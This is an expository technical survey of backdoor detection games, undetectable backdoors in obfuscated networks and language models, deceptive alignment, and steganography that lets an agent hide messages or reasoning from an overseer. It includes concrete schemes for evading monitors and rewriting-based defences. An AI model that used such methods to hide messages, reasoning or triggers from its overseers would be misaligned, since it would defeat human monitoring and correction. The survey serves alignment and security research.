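*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) shows how hard the question about the whole model can be. It considers networks of ReLU units and triggers that consist of a small patch of fixed pixel values, which forces a chosen verdict whatever the rest of the image shows. Deciding whether a network has such a trigger is $\Sigma_2^P$-complete, which is probably harder than NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a completed Sudoku grid, but someone who guesses the right patch still has to establish that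 it works on every possible image. (This concerns the hardest networks, and typical ones may be easier.)

An overseer that waits for the input can also concentrate its effort on that input. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) constructs tasks on which an attacker can defeat every defence that stays within a stated training budget and fixes its model before seeing the input. A defence that does extra work after seeing the input can still respond correctly.

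The bank can run the signature check on each application only if it has found the check in the code. If the firm has hidden the check, the bank's options are less clear.

### A game between agent and overseer

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) treats run-time detection as a game between an attacker and a defender, who correspond here to the agent and the overseer. Every model in the game outputs 0 or 1 and belongs to a known class $\mathcal F$.

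1. The agent, which knows the overseer's detection method, chooses a distribution $\mathcal D$ of inputs and an original function $f$ from the class.
2. Chance picks a trigger $x^*$ from $\mathcal D$.
3. The agent sees $x^*$ and chooses an altered function $f^*$ from the same class. It must differ from $f$ on $x^*$, and it may differ from $f$ on at most a share $\varepsilon$ of inputs drawn from $\mathcal D$.
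4. A coin toss decides whether the overseer receives $f$ with a fresh random input $x$, or $f^*$ with the trigger $x^*$.
5. The overseer accepts or rejects. It wins if it accepts the original pair or rejects the altered one.

The overseer has white-box access to the function it receives, and can draw random inputs from $\mathcal D$ and see that function's answers to them. It never sees the other function. If the agent breaks the rule in step 3, the overseer wins the altered case automatically. The class is $\varepsilon$-defendable with confidence $1-\delta$ if some detection method wins with probability at least $1-\delta$ against every agent.

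In the bank's case, $f$ is the classifier that an honest firm would have delivered, and $x^*$ is the application of a randomly chosen customer. The firm has to alter the classifier so that it gives the wrong verdict to this customer and to hardly anyone else. The profile-cleaning service instead altered applications to suit a finished classifier. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) points out that the agent in this game can choose the distribution, which makes defence harder, but has no influence over which input becomes the trigger.

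### Why the trigger has to be random

Without that last restriction, the overseer can be helpless even when the models are extremely simple. Suppose inputs are 128-bit strings, all equally likely, and each function in the class outputs 1 on a single string $a$ and 0 on all others. We call this function $\mathbb 1_a$.

If the agent could see $x^*$ before choosing $f$, it could set $f=\mathbb 1_{x^*}$ and $f^*=\mathbb 1_b$, where $b$ is another random string. These functions disagree on only two of the $2^{128}$ inputs. In both the honest and altered cases, the overseer receives a function with one random special string, plus an unrelated random input, so it can't do better than a coin toss at telling the cases apart. The agent has removed a backdoor from $f$ instead of adding one to $f^*$, and $f^*$ contains no sign of the removal.

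Under the actual rules, the agent must commit to some $f=\mathbb 1_a$ first. A random $x^*$ almost never equals $a$, so $f(x^*)=0$, and the only function in the class that equals 1 at $x^*$ is $\mathbb 1_{x^*}$. So an overseer that rejects whenever the value at $x^*$ is 1 will almost never lose.

### What an overseer with unlimited time can achieve

For other classes, the overseer's chances depend on how flexible the class is. A class *shatters* a set of inputs if, for every way of labelling them 0 or 1, it contains a function that gives those labels. Its Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension is the size of the largest set it shatters. For example, the class of classifiers that approve everybody above some income has VC dimension 1. The cutoff can be set to approve or refuse any one applicant, but no cutoff approves the poorer of two applicants and refuses the richer. For neural networks, the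 VC dimension is similar to the number of parameters, according to *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion article from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which developed the game.

For a class of VC dimension $d$, Christiano and colleagues prove that the best confidence an overseer with unlimited time can reach is

$$\max\left(\tfrac12,\; 1-\Theta(d\,\varepsilon)\right),$$

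where $\Theta$ means "up to a constant factor". More exactly, the agent can make the overseer fail with probability at least $(d-1)\varepsilon/2$, and the overseer can keep its failure probability below $15d\varepsilon$, until these figures reach one half. With $d=10^6$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-9}$, the product $d\varepsilon$ is $10^{-3}$, and the overseer's best failure rate lies between 0.05% and 1.5%. If the agent may change one input in a million instead of one in a billion, it can reduce the overseer to guessing.

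The agent achieves the lower figure by using a million inputs that the class shatters. It gives one of them nearly all the probability and each of the others one in a billion. It labels the rare inputs at random to get $f$, then flips the label of $x^*$ to get $f^*$. A random labelling with one label flipped is still a random labelling, so the overseer can only guess when it receives a rare input. This happens about one time in a thousand, and half of those guesses are wrong. White-box access doesn't help, because the overseer can't infer the correct label for a rare input from the labels on the others.

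### Retraining and voting

To reach the other figure, the overseer tries to predict what the original function would have answered on the input in question. It does this by training new models on the suspect model's own answers:

1. Draw about $1/(5\varepsilon)$ random inputs and record the suspect model's answers.
2. Use these examples to predict the answer on the input $x'$ that has just arrived.
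3. Repeat with fresh random inputs many times.
4. Reject $x'$ if more than half of the predictions differ from the suspect model's answer.

With the numbers above, each batch contains 200 million examples. If the model is backdoored, a batch has at most a 20% chance of including an input on which $f$ and $f^*$ disagree. A batch with no such input is a valid sample of the original function. From such a batch, a learning method developed by Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth predicts the original answer with an error rate of at most $d/m$, where $m$ is the batch size, or 0.5% here. A single much larger batch would work badly because it would probably include some altered answers, perhaps even the trigger's. Most small batches contain none, and the vote outweighs those that do.

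With enough repetitions, the overseer wrongly rejects at most 1% of ordinary inputs and wrongly accepts at most about 2% of triggers. These bounds average to the 1.5% in the theorem. Two thousand repetitions would be plenty, but they require 400 billion recorded answers. A bank with a million honest applications a year might still have to look into 10,000 false alarms. The game makes triggers as common as ordinary inputs, but in practice they could be so rare that nearly every alarm is false.

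The method doesn't use the weights, so an overseer with unlimited time could apply it to a model it can only query. But the learning method takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues also analyse an alternative that draws a single function at random, favouring those that agree with the suspect model on most inputs, and compares its answer on $x'$ with the suspect model's. The bound on its failure rate is larger by a factor of order $\log(1/d\varepsilon)$, which is about 7 in the example. They consider this alternative more promising in practice, because an overseer might approximate it by randomly varying the suspect model's weights instead of training thousands of models from scratch.

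### When an efficient learner exists

An overseer limited to polynomial time can use the same voting method if it has a fast enough learner. A class is efficiently PAC (probably approximately correct) learnable if a polynomial-time algorithm can, with high probability, closely approximate any function in the class from random labelled examples drawn from any distribution. Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time overseer can reach any chosen confidence below 1 whenever $\varepsilon$ is smaller than some fixed inverse polynomial in the input length and $1/\delta$. Without a limit on $\varepsilon$, even unlimited time would not be enough.

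Efficient learnability implies efficient defendability, since the overseer can use the fast learner instead of the exponential-time one. The converse fails if all parties have access to a random oracle, a public function whose outputs are truly random. The counterexample is a class of $2^n$ functions, each with its own key $K$, whose output on $x$ is the oracle's output on $K$ followed by $x$. No efficient algorithm can learn such a function from examples. But any two of them disagree on about half of all inputs, so the agent can't find an $f^*$ close enough to $f$, and the overseer wins by accepting everything.

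This example is rather trivial, because there is no backdoor to detect. Christiano and colleagues therefore add functions that have one exceptional input written into their description. The agent can now plant a backdoor, but the overseer can look up which input is exceptional. They conjecture that a version without the oracle exists if one-way functions do. Decision trees are their more natural example. An overseer can defend them against backdoors faster than anyone could learn them, as a later section explains.

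Agents that can only poison the training data are also limited by what training can learn. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers a planter who installs a secret rule for recognising triggers using only the labels of training examples. Training installs the rule by learning it from examples, so an overseer with equally many labelled examples can run the same training and obtain its own copy. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The planter's success and the overseer's recovery of the rule rose together when the secret was a single position in the input, and both stayed at chance when recovering the secret meant solving a problem related to LWE.

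The overseer needs those labelled examples, and Kaneko acknowledges that a planter can make triggers hard to obtain. The result also depends on the planter having no other way to influence the model. In the game of Christiano and colleagues, the agent writes $f^*$ directly and can include rules that no training procedure would learn from examples.

### Programs that hide how they work

Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it behaves the same but its workings cannot be read from its code. Ideally, having the code would be no more useful than being able to run it. In 2001, Barak and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program, and proposed a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. If two programs are the same size and give the same output on every input, no polynomial-time test can distinguish their iO-obfuscated versions. For example, one program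 might compute $(x+1)^2$ and the other $x^2+2x+1$. If they are padded to the same length before obfuscation, nobody can efficiently work out from the result which formula the programmer wrote.

For two decades it was unclear whether iO was possible. Constructions relied on new assumptions, several of which cryptanalysts broke. In 2021, Jain, Lin and Sahai built iO from well-studied assumptions. However, as Jain, Lin and colleagues (2022) note, a quantum computer could break one of these in polynomial time. In *Obfuscating Pseudorandom Functions is Post-Quantum Complete*, Branco, Jain and Srinivasan (2025) say the main open question in the area is whether iO can survive quantum attack. All the current lattice-based candidates rely on non-standard assumptions, many of which have been broken. Backdoors that use iO therefore have weaker foundations than those that use signatures or LWE, at least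 against an overseer with a quantum computer.

The proof that overseers can fail at run time also needs a *puncturable* pseudorandom function. A pseudorandom function uses a secret key $K$ to assign each input an output that looks random to anyone without the key. If the function is puncturable, the keyholder can make a punctured key that gives the right output on every input except a chosen one. The output on that input looks like a random bit even to someone who has the punctured key. Suppose the outputs on 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 1, 0, 1 and 1. Someone with a key punctured at 11 can compute the first three but gets no useful hint about the fourth. One-way functions are enough to build puncturable pseudorandom functions.

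### A trigger that no efficient overseer can recognise

Let $C_K$ be a program that computes a puncturable pseudorandom function with a one-bit output. The agent makes all inputs equally likely and uses three obfuscated programs:

- $f$ is the obfuscation of $C_K$.
- $\tilde f$ uses a key punctured at $x^*$ and has the correct answer for $x^*$, $C_K(x^*)$, written in separately.
- $f^*$ is the same as $\tilde f$ except that the answer for $x^*$ is the wrong one, $1-C_K(x^*)$.

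The agent plays $f$ and $f^*$, and $\tilde f$ appears only in the proof. Christiano and colleagues show that the overseer can't efficiently distinguish the two pairs in the game by connecting them through a chain:

$$(f,x)\;\approx\;(f,x^*)\;\approx\;(\tilde f,x^*)\;\approx\;(f^*,x^*).$$

The pairs $(f,x)$ and $(f,x^*)$ have exactly the same distribution, since $x$ and $x^*$ are both random and the agent chose $f$ without knowing either. Replacing $f$ with $\tilde f$ makes no detectable difference because the two programs compute the same function, and iO hides which of two such programs was obfuscated. The last replacement changes the stored answer from right to wrong. An overseer that noticed this change could distinguish the true output at the punctured input from a random bit, which the puncturing rules out.

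So no polynomial-time overseer wins with probability noticeably above one half, even though it can see the complete program and the trigger. The result assumes only that iO and one-way functions exist, and it applies to the class of all polynomial-size circuits. Circuits are networks of simple logical operations, and they can express essentially anything that neural networks can.

An overseer with unlimited time would win almost every time, since $f$ and $f^*$ differ on only one of the $2^n$ inputs, far fewer than the VC bound requires. It could try every key until it found the one that matched the program's other answers, then compute the correct answer for $x'$. Hilton (2024) points out in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment* that a defender who knew the secret key could also win. Giving the overseer a record of how the agent built the model might therefore help, as a later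 section discusses.

The theorem proves that no efficient detector works for every circuit, but the original function $f$ gives verdicts that look random, so nobody would buy it to assess loans. An efficient detector might still work for the circuits that people want to use.

Christiano and colleagues ask whether an efficient detector exists for circuits of logarithmic depth, in which the longest chain of operations grows only as fast as the logarithm of the input length. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn these circuits if a problem related to factoring is hard. That rules out only defences that rely on a general learner. The version that Christiano and colleagues published in 2025 still lists the question as open, and nobody appears to have answered it since. *Pseudorandom Functions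 in $\mathsf{NC}^1$ from LWE/LPN/CDH* (2026) concerns pseudorandom functions that fit within this depth, which could be used in an impossibility proof, but the existing proof would also need the obfuscated programs to be that shallow.

### Obfuscated neural networks and language models

In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) use iO to hide backdoors in models that do useful work. They return to the case of inspection before use, and assume that even an honest firm obfuscates its models. The honest firm trains a network in any way it likes, converts it to a circuit, obfuscates the circuit, and converts the result back to a network. The conversions introduce a rounding error, which the firm can make as small as it wants.

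A dishonest firm adds a check just before the obfuscation. It divides each input into its significant digits $w$ and two strings, $s$ and $\sigma$, stored in the least significant digits. The check uses a seed-stretching program $G$ like the one in the first section, known as a pseudorandom generator. If $C$ is the honest circuit, the backdoored one is

$$\tilde C(w,s,\sigma)=\begin{cases}\text{the verdict the firm wants} & \text{if } G(s)=t \text{ and } \sigma \text{ is a valid signature of } w,\\ C(w) & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

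where $t=G(s^*)$ for a secret seed $s^*$. To doctor an application, the firm writes $s^*$ and a signature into its last digits.

To see why inspection fails, suppose that $G$ stretches 128 bits to 256 and that $t$ is a truly random 256-bit string. $G$ can produce only a tiny fraction of such strings, so almost certainly no seed produces $t$ and the check never passes. The circuit then computes the same function as the honest one, so iO makes their obfuscated versions indistinguishable. Changing $t$ from a random string to $G(s^*)$ is also undetectable, because the generator's outputs look random. The signature makes the backdoor non-replicable, since a customer who learns $s^*$ still can't sign a different application.

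Kalavasis and colleagues thus combine non-replicability with white-box undetectability, which Goldwasser and colleagues had left open, for every training method followed by obfuscation.

Language models need a different kind of trigger, because text has no insignificant digits. Kalavasis and colleagues assume a steganographic method that can hide the seed in an ordinary-looking prompt. In their example, a correctly spelled word stands for 0 and a common misspelling for 1. At one bit per word, a random 128-bit seed would need about 64 misspellings, so a practical version would have to be less conspicuous. The delivered program contains an honest model and a malicious one, and the seed switches between them. This version has no signature check, and they leave non-replicability for language models to future work.

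Kalavasis and colleagues argue that honest firms have reasons to obfuscate their models in this way, such as protecting trade secrets and private training data, in response to the objection that such firms don't do so. They compare the practice to Microsoft distributing Office without its source code. But a bank can refuse obfuscated models, like models with the noise that Choudhary and colleagues add, if honest firms will supply the network as it came out of training. An AI developer checking a model it trained itself already has the unobfuscated version. The theorem is more worrying for an overseer that must accept whatever a supplier delivers.

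The trigger is also much easier to catch at run time than the one in the game. The bank can change the last few digits of an incoming application and run the classifier again. An application that was approved only because of the trigger will now be refused, because the seed and signature no longer match. Kalavasis and colleagues concede that adding noise to the input, or having another language model correct the spelling, would defeat their constructions. They say that modified attacks could get round such fixes, but do not prove that any would.

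### Models that behave well only in training

Christiano and colleagues were interested in backdoors mainly as an analogy for deceptive alignment. This is the possibility that an AI system works out how its developers want it to behave, behaves that way while it appears to be in training, and stops when it sees signs that training is over. In the analogy, $\mathcal D$ is the training distribution, $f$ is a fully cooperative model, $f^*$ is the deceptive one, and $x^*$ is an input that makes it stop cooperating. The training process takes the agent's place, so no firm or person plants the backdoor.

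ARC argues that $\varepsilon$ should be small compared with $1/d$, because a deceptive model that misbehaved more often would do so repeatedly during training, which would correct it. This argument assumes that the amount of training data grows in proportion to the number of parameters. The theorem about unlimited overseers then implies that retraining and voting would work if deceptive alignment followed the rules of the game.

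Retraining the model several times and taking a vote helps the overseer avoid a trigger chosen by chance, but a deceptive model's trigger isn't random. The model stops cooperating on inputs that its own reasoning picks out, such as those showing that nobody is checking. ARC expects that a new model trained in much the same way could develop the same deception. All the retrained models might then agree with the suspect one, and the vote would not expose the deception. Other methods that favour simple or typical functions could also fail, since pursuing a goal deceptively may itself be a fairly simple and general strategy.

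The impossibility theorem doesn't carry over directly either, because ordinary training is very unlikely to produce an obfuscated pseudorandom function with a punctured key. ARC still takes the result as a warning, because people can't yet read most of what trained networks compute, and a network could become obfuscated in this looser sense by accident. How seriously to take the warning depends on whether this difficulty resembles the cryptographic kind, which the theorem doesn't establish. The two may differ, since better tools might make a trained network readable but no efficient tool would work against iO.

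ARC describes the underlying difficulty as choosing which constraints to place on the agent. An agent with no constraints always wins the game, but any particular constraint may misrepresent what training does. ARC suggests several replacements for the random trigger. The original function might have to be one that a learner could acquire from a dataset, or the agent might have limited computing power. The agent might also choose the trigger itself, as long as the trigger satisfied some condition that is hard to check. This last version seems closest to deceptive alignment, since a deceptive model might wait for convincing evidence that training has ended, which its overseers may find hard to fake.

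## Messages hidden in ordinary output

An agent can also hide a message in otherwise good work. A report it writes for the bank might be accurate and clear, yet carry a message to somebody else in its choice of words. The earlier example of the cat pictures works only if an agent can hide messages from a more capable overseer. Since the 1980s, cryptographers have studied when this is possible, and they call it steganography.

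### The prisoners' problem

*The Prisoners' Problem and the Subliminal Channel* (Simmons, 1984) describes two prisoners planning an escape. They can communicate only through a warden, who reads every message and will send them both to solitary confinement if they are caught using a code. For an AI system, the agent is the prisoner writing the message, the overseer is the warden, and the prisoner receiving it may be a person, another model, or the same agent at a later time.

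Simmons's own solution used the extra bits that prove who sent a message. As he recalls in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, the prisoners can turn some of these bits into a hidden channel. With 100 bits, they could use 40 for the escape plan and keep 60 for authentication. Under reasonable conditions, detecting the channel is as hard as breaking the underlying cipher.

Later definitions cover any kind of output. Cachin, in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, compares the distribution $P_C$ of ordinary outputs with the distribution $P_S$ of outputs that carry messages, using their relative entropy:

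$$D(P_C\,\|\,P_S)=\sum_x P_C(x)\,\ln\frac{P_C(x)}{P_S(x)}.$$

A scheme is $\epsilon$-secure if the relative entropy $D$ between ordinary output and output with hidden messages is below $\epsilon$. It is perfectly secure if $D$ is zero, which means the two distributions are identical. No test can tell them apart with an advantage above $\sqrt{D/2}$, however long it runs. At $D=0.0002$ the advantage is at most 0.01. But relative entropy adds up over independent outputs, so after 10,000 of them it reaches 2. The bound is then 1, which no longer rules out a perfect test.

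In *Provably Secure Steganography*, Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002) require only that no polynomial-time overseer have more than a negligible advantage in telling output with hidden messages from ordinary output. Their overseer knows the hiding method and the honest distribution, chooses the hidden messages, and lacks only the key.

### Drafting until the bit fits

In the simplest scheme, the agent and the receiver share the key $K$ of a pseudorandom function $F_K$ that outputs one bit. To send the $i$-th bit of a message, the agent drafts outputs in the ordinary way until it finds a draft $d$ for which $F_K(i,d)$ equals that bit, then sends $d$. The receiver computes $F_K(i,d)$ to recover the bit.

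The agent can leak a 128-bit cryptographic key in a text of 128 sentences by redrafting each sentence until it matches the next bit of the key. Each draft has an even chance of matching, so a sentence takes two drafts on average and the whole text takes about 256.

Any overseer that could detect the hidden messages could also break the pseudorandom function: someone could use it to tell whether a box contains $F_K$ with a random key or a truly random function.

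1. Run the agent's procedure with the box in place of $F_K$.
2. Give the outputs to the overseer.
3. If the overseer reports hidden messages, guess that the box contains $F_K$.

If $F_K$ were a truly random function, the agent would in effect toss a coin to accept or reject each new draft, regardless of what the draft says. Its outputs would then have exactly the same distribution as an honest agent's. So any advantage the overseer has at detecting messages is also an advantage at distinguishing $F_K$ from a random function. Pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions do, and Hopper and colleagues show that secure steganography is impossible without one-way functions.

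The coin-toss argument fails if drafts repeat, because the function gives the same draft the same bit every time. Suppose the only possible outputs are "yes", with probability 0.9, and "no", with probability 0.1. A quarter of the time neither fits, and in the remaining cases the agent would send "no" 37% of the time instead of 10%. Hopper and colleagues therefore let the agent write at most two drafts and make it send the second whether or not it fits. The probability of sending any particular output $d$ is then

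$$\tfrac12\Pr[d]+\tfrac12\Pr[d]=\Pr[d],$$

exactly as for an honest agent. But now at most three quarters of outputs carry the right bit, so the agent has to send each bit many times and let the receiver take a majority vote. If drafts rarely repeat, 111 copies bring the chance of error below one in a million.

To send fewer outputs, an agent has to write more drafts. If outputs vary enough, it can hide 8 bits in each one by writing about 256 drafts, so 128 bits take 16 outputs and about 4,096 drafts. Hiding all 128 bits in one output would take about $2^{128}$ drafts. Hopper and colleagues prove that if a scheme has to work with any honest distribution and can only draw samples from it, then with $t$ drafts it can hide at most about $\log_2 t$ bits in an output.

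### What the agent needs

To hide a message, an agent needs a real choice of outputs. If its most likely output has probability ¼, it can't safely hide more than 2 bits in one output, however many drafts it writes. For example, hiding one of eight equally likely messages takes 3 bits. Under any given key, the most likely output can stand for only one of the eight, so the agent would send that output at most one time in eight. An honest agent sends it one time in four, and an overseer that saw enough outputs would notice the difference.

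The agent must also be able to produce honest-looking output. Hopper and colleagues prove that any secure scheme contains a way of sampling from the honest distribution, since its own outputs are such samples. If honest output means prose by a particular human expert, a more capable overseer may know that expert's style better than the agent can imitate it, and so detect the imitation. But if it means whatever the agent would have written anyway, the agent only has to write as usual, and the overseer may have no sample known to be free of hidden messages for comparison.

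Finally, the agent and the receiver need a key that the overseer doesn't have. If they share one, an overseer with white-box access to the agent might find it in the agent's weights or instructions. But von Ahn and Hopper's *Public-Key Steganography* shows that they don't need to share a secret. The agent can use the receiver's public key, which anyone may know, and only the receiver can extract the message. This version can be secure only against overseers with limited computation.

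### Hiding a message without changing the distribution

A language model can compute the probability of each word it might write next, so it doesn't have to rely on repeated drafts. Schroeder de Witt, Sokota and colleagues (2022), in *Perfectly Secure Steganography Using Minimum Entropy Coupling*, characterise every scheme that is perfectly secure in Cachin's sense. The agent first encrypts the message, so that it looks like random bits. It then uses a coupling, which is a joint distribution $\gamma(x,c)$ of encrypted messages $x$ and outputs $c$ that satisfies

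$$\sum_c\gamma(x,c)=P_X(x)\quad\text{and}\quad\sum_x\gamma(x,c)=P_C(c).$$

Given the encrypted message $x$, the agent picks each output $c$ with probability $\gamma(c\mid x)$. A scheme is perfectly secure if and only if it works this way.

Suppose that an agent with no message to hide would write "large" as the next word with probability 0.7 and "big" with probability 0.3. To hide an encrypted bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1, the agent always writes "large" on a 0. On a 1, it writes "large" 40% of the time and "big" 60%. Overall, it still writes "large" with probability $0.5+0.5\times0.4=0.7$. A receiver who sees "big" knows that the bit was 1. A receiver who sees "large" can be only 71% sure that it was 0, but later words can supply the missing information.

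The coupling with the lowest entropy carries the most information. Finding it exactly is NP-hard, but fast algorithms get within one bit of the minimum. The approximation reduces capacity somewhat but doesn't reduce security, because both sums still hold exactly. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested the method on GPT-2, a speech model and an image model. The divergence they measured was no larger than rounding error and many orders of magnitude below that of three earlier methods. Their method also generally hid more bits per step. However, *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding* (2026) notes that the method sometimes gets bits wrong and is too slow for practical use with a language model's full vocabulary.

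An overseer can't detect such a message from the text, however skilled it is or however much computing power it has. But the receiver has to compute the same probabilities as the agent, which normally requires the same model and prompt. The key must also be as long as all the agent's hidden messages combined. If the agent stretches a short key instead, an overseer with enough computing power could in principle detect the messages.

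### Watermarks that readers cannot notice

A watermark is a simpler hidden message, from which the keyholder learns only that a certain model wrote the text. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) shows how to construct one for any language model, assuming only that one-way functions exist. The keyholder can detect the watermark without knowing the prompt.

One watermarking scheme writes each token (a word or part of a word) as a string of bits. If the model gives the next bit a probability $p$ of being 1, the watermarked model outputs 1 whenever $u$, a pseudorandom number between 0 and 1 computed from a secret key, is at most $p$. This happens with probability $p$, so the text looks the same as text without the watermark. Someone with the key can recompute each $u$ and check whether 1s tend to go with low values of $u$ and 0s with high values.

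To measure this, the keyholder adds up $\ln(1/u)$ for every 1 and $\ln(1/(1-u))$ for every 0. Unmarked text averages 1 per bit, and the watermark raises the expected total by 0.69 times the text's entropy in bits. A text of 1,000 tokens is about 17,000 bits long in this encoding. With 3 bits of entropy per token, the watermark would add about 2,080 to the total, whereas chance typically moves it by about 130.

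Reusing the same numbers $u$ in different answers would leave a pattern, so the model generates the opening of each answer with ordinary randomness. Once the opening is unpredictable enough, the model derives the remaining numbers from the opening and the key. A polynomial-time overseer then cannot tell whether the model adds watermarks, however many times it queries the model and whatever prompts it uses. *Excuse me, sir?* (Zamir, 2024) extends the method to hide an arbitrary message.

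An overseer with unlimited time could detect a watermark by collecting enough answers and trying every key. An ordinary overseer can also detect one if the answers are predictable enough. If the answers that carry the watermark have at most $t$ bits of unpredictability, the number of queries needed grows exponentially with $t$, so detection is feasible when $t$ is small.

### Rewriting the output

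An overseer can also destroy a hidden message without knowing whether there is one, by discarding the agent's output and independently drawing a new one. Christ and colleagues show that an overseer can remove any undetectable watermark this way, using the watermarked model itself. The overseer asks for an answer and keeps only the first token, then asks for a continuation and keeps only the next token, and so on. Each token must follow the unwatermarked model's distribution almost exactly, because otherwise the overseer could detect the watermark by repeating the query. Christ and colleagues calculate that at 2023 GPT-4 prices, this would have raised the cost of an 8,000-token text from $0.48 to $960. The proof also assumes that the model keeps no memory between queries, since an agent that counted its queries could hide a bit in each token.

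Usually the overseer wants to keep the agent's ideas and change only the wording. Hopper and colleagues model this as a rule about which replacements are allowed. Let $\delta$ be the largest probability, over all possible replacements, that the rule would let a random honest output turn into that replacement. If $\delta=1$, the overseer can substitute the same document for everything the agent sends, and no message gets through. If $\delta$ is smaller, no scheme that withstands every such overseer can reliably send more than

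$$\log_2(1/\delta)$$

bits per output. For instance, if the overseer reduces every essay to one of four equally common summaries, $\delta$ is ¼ and each essay can carry at most 2 bits.

Below that limit, error correction can preserve the message. In the simplest scheme, the agent and the receiver use their shared key to generate the same two outputs, one for 0 and one for 1. The agent sends one of them, and the receiver checks which of the two could have produced the rewritten version. If both could have, the receiver learns nothing from that output, so the agent repeats the bit with a fresh pair each time. After $n$ repetitions, the chance that the receiver still can't identify the bit is at most $\delta^n$. Even with $\delta=0.9$, 200 outputs bring it below one in a billion.

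Mazor, Morgan and Pass, in *Can We Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?*, describe recent watermarking schemes that remain readable after someone changes a constant fraction of the tokens, although these schemes make strong assumptions about entropy. Mathew, Matthews and colleagues, in *Hidden in Plain Text*, found that a robust code can also arise indirectly from training pressures, without anyone designing it.

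A more capable overseer should be good at rewording the agent's output, and rewording removes messages that depend on wording. Rewording doesn't remove messages in the substance of the work, such as which of several equally sound plans the agent recommends. To remove those, the overseer would have to make the choice itself.

### Leaving less room

The overseer can instead limit how much the agent can write. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the capacity for hidden messages grows with the number of tokens times the entropy per token, typically several bits. At 3 bits per token, a 1,000-token report can hide up to 3,000 bits, enough for 23 keys of 128 bits each.

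An agent that must pick one of eight fixed answers can convey at most 3 bits per answer, and one that must reply "approve" or "refuse" can convey at most one bit per verdict. These limits hold whatever code the agent uses, even if it doesn't try to avoid detection. But the bits add up, so an agent that gives a thousand verdicts can leak up to 1,000 bits. Wang and Moulin prove in *Perfectly Secure Steganography* that the length of even a perfectly secure hidden message can grow in proportion to the amount of ordinary output, at least when the parts of that output are independent.

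A fixed format also deprives the overseer of anything useful the agent could have said in free text. When a task's output has a standard form, such as a sorted list, the overseer can require that form without losing anything. If the agent's choices should be random, the overseer can supply the random numbers and check the result, as a later section explains.

### What language models have managed so far

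The theorems assume an agent that can compute a pseudorandom function and throw away drafts. A language model that must write its answer straight out may be unable to do either. In 2025, *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* reported that leading models could not hide even short messages from a monitor under standard conditions, but could if they had an unmonitored scratchpad and had agreed on a code. Models did somewhat better in preliminary experiments in *The Steganographic Potentials of Language Models*. Commercial models prompted to hide 24 bits achieved up to 65% accuracy and mostly escaped detection, and open models trained for the purpose achieved up to 60% with 4 bits.

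Fine-tuning can make models much better at hiding messages. In *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026), researchers trained models to hide 32-bit secrets in text. After training, just over half of the texts carried all 32 bits correctly, whereas guessing would succeed about once in four billion tries. The models' scores on standard benchmarks fell by only 0.8% to 6.4% on average. *StegoBench*, which covers 18 ways of hiding information in text, indicates that fine-tuning works when the model can encode a message by choosing individual tokens separately.

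Agents with tools can run the cryptography as ordinary software. *Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) concludes that leading agents can now implement sophisticated schemes, and that the main remaining barrier is coordination. Agents that could not communicate beforehand must settle on the same scheme, key and parameters.

Hidden reasoning is harder for a model than hidden messaging because the model must work out the content as it writes, using the hidden text as notes. Hidden reasoning matters to overseers that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. It is hard to demonstrate because a model may solve the hidden task without using the hidden text. *NEST* (2026) therefore counts a success only if the monitor notices nothing and the model fails the same task both when it answers directly and when it writes irrelevant filler first.

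*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) compared models' ability to hide values they were given with their ability to reason in hidden form. When given a code and examples, several models could hide supplied values accurately without arousing a monitor's suspicion, but essentially none could reason that way. The models encoded the first few steps of a calculation correctly, probably because they had worked those out internally and were only copying them down, but encoded the rest at chance level. With reinforcement learning, a 35-billion-parameter model learned to hide supplied values almost perfectly within about a hundred training steps. On a five-step hidden calculation, it still encoded only 69% of values correctly after 760 steps, where guessing would give 50%.

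The exception was a packing puzzle whose visible answer consists of many arbitrary choices. Of nine models, only GPT-5.5 tracked a hidden state with two possible values through 24 steps. It got the final answer right 92% of the time, compared with 46% when it wrote nothing down. The 35-billion-parameter model learned to do a nine-step version perfectly in about 20 training steps. A 397-billion-parameter model did so by training step 30, even though the researchers rewarded only its final answer, not its use of the code. These results fit the theory that the room for hidden content depends on how much freedom the model has in choosing its output.

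### Judging hidden content by its use

Both standard definitions compare an output with honest output, and for a model's written reasoning there may be no honest sample. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, propose looking at what a text helps its reader to do. They give it to the suspected receiver and to a *sentinel*, a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code. If $I_{\text{rec}}$ and $I_{\text{sen}}$ are the improvements that each gains on a chosen task, the steganographic gap is

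$$\Delta=I_{\text{rec}}-I_{\text{sen}}.$$

Suppose both models answer 50% of questions correctly without the text. If the text raises the receiver to 90% and the sentinel to 60%, the gap is 30 percentage points. Dividing that gap by the receiver's gain of 40 points gives a normalised gap of 0.75, which is the share of the receiver's benefit that the sentinel misses.

This test can expose even a perfectly secure message, because the overseer examines the receiver's behaviour as well as the text. But the overseer must be able to intercept the text, replay it to both models and test their responses safely. It must also choose a task on which the message helps, and the message must have its effect during the test, so an instruction to act next year would produce no gap today.

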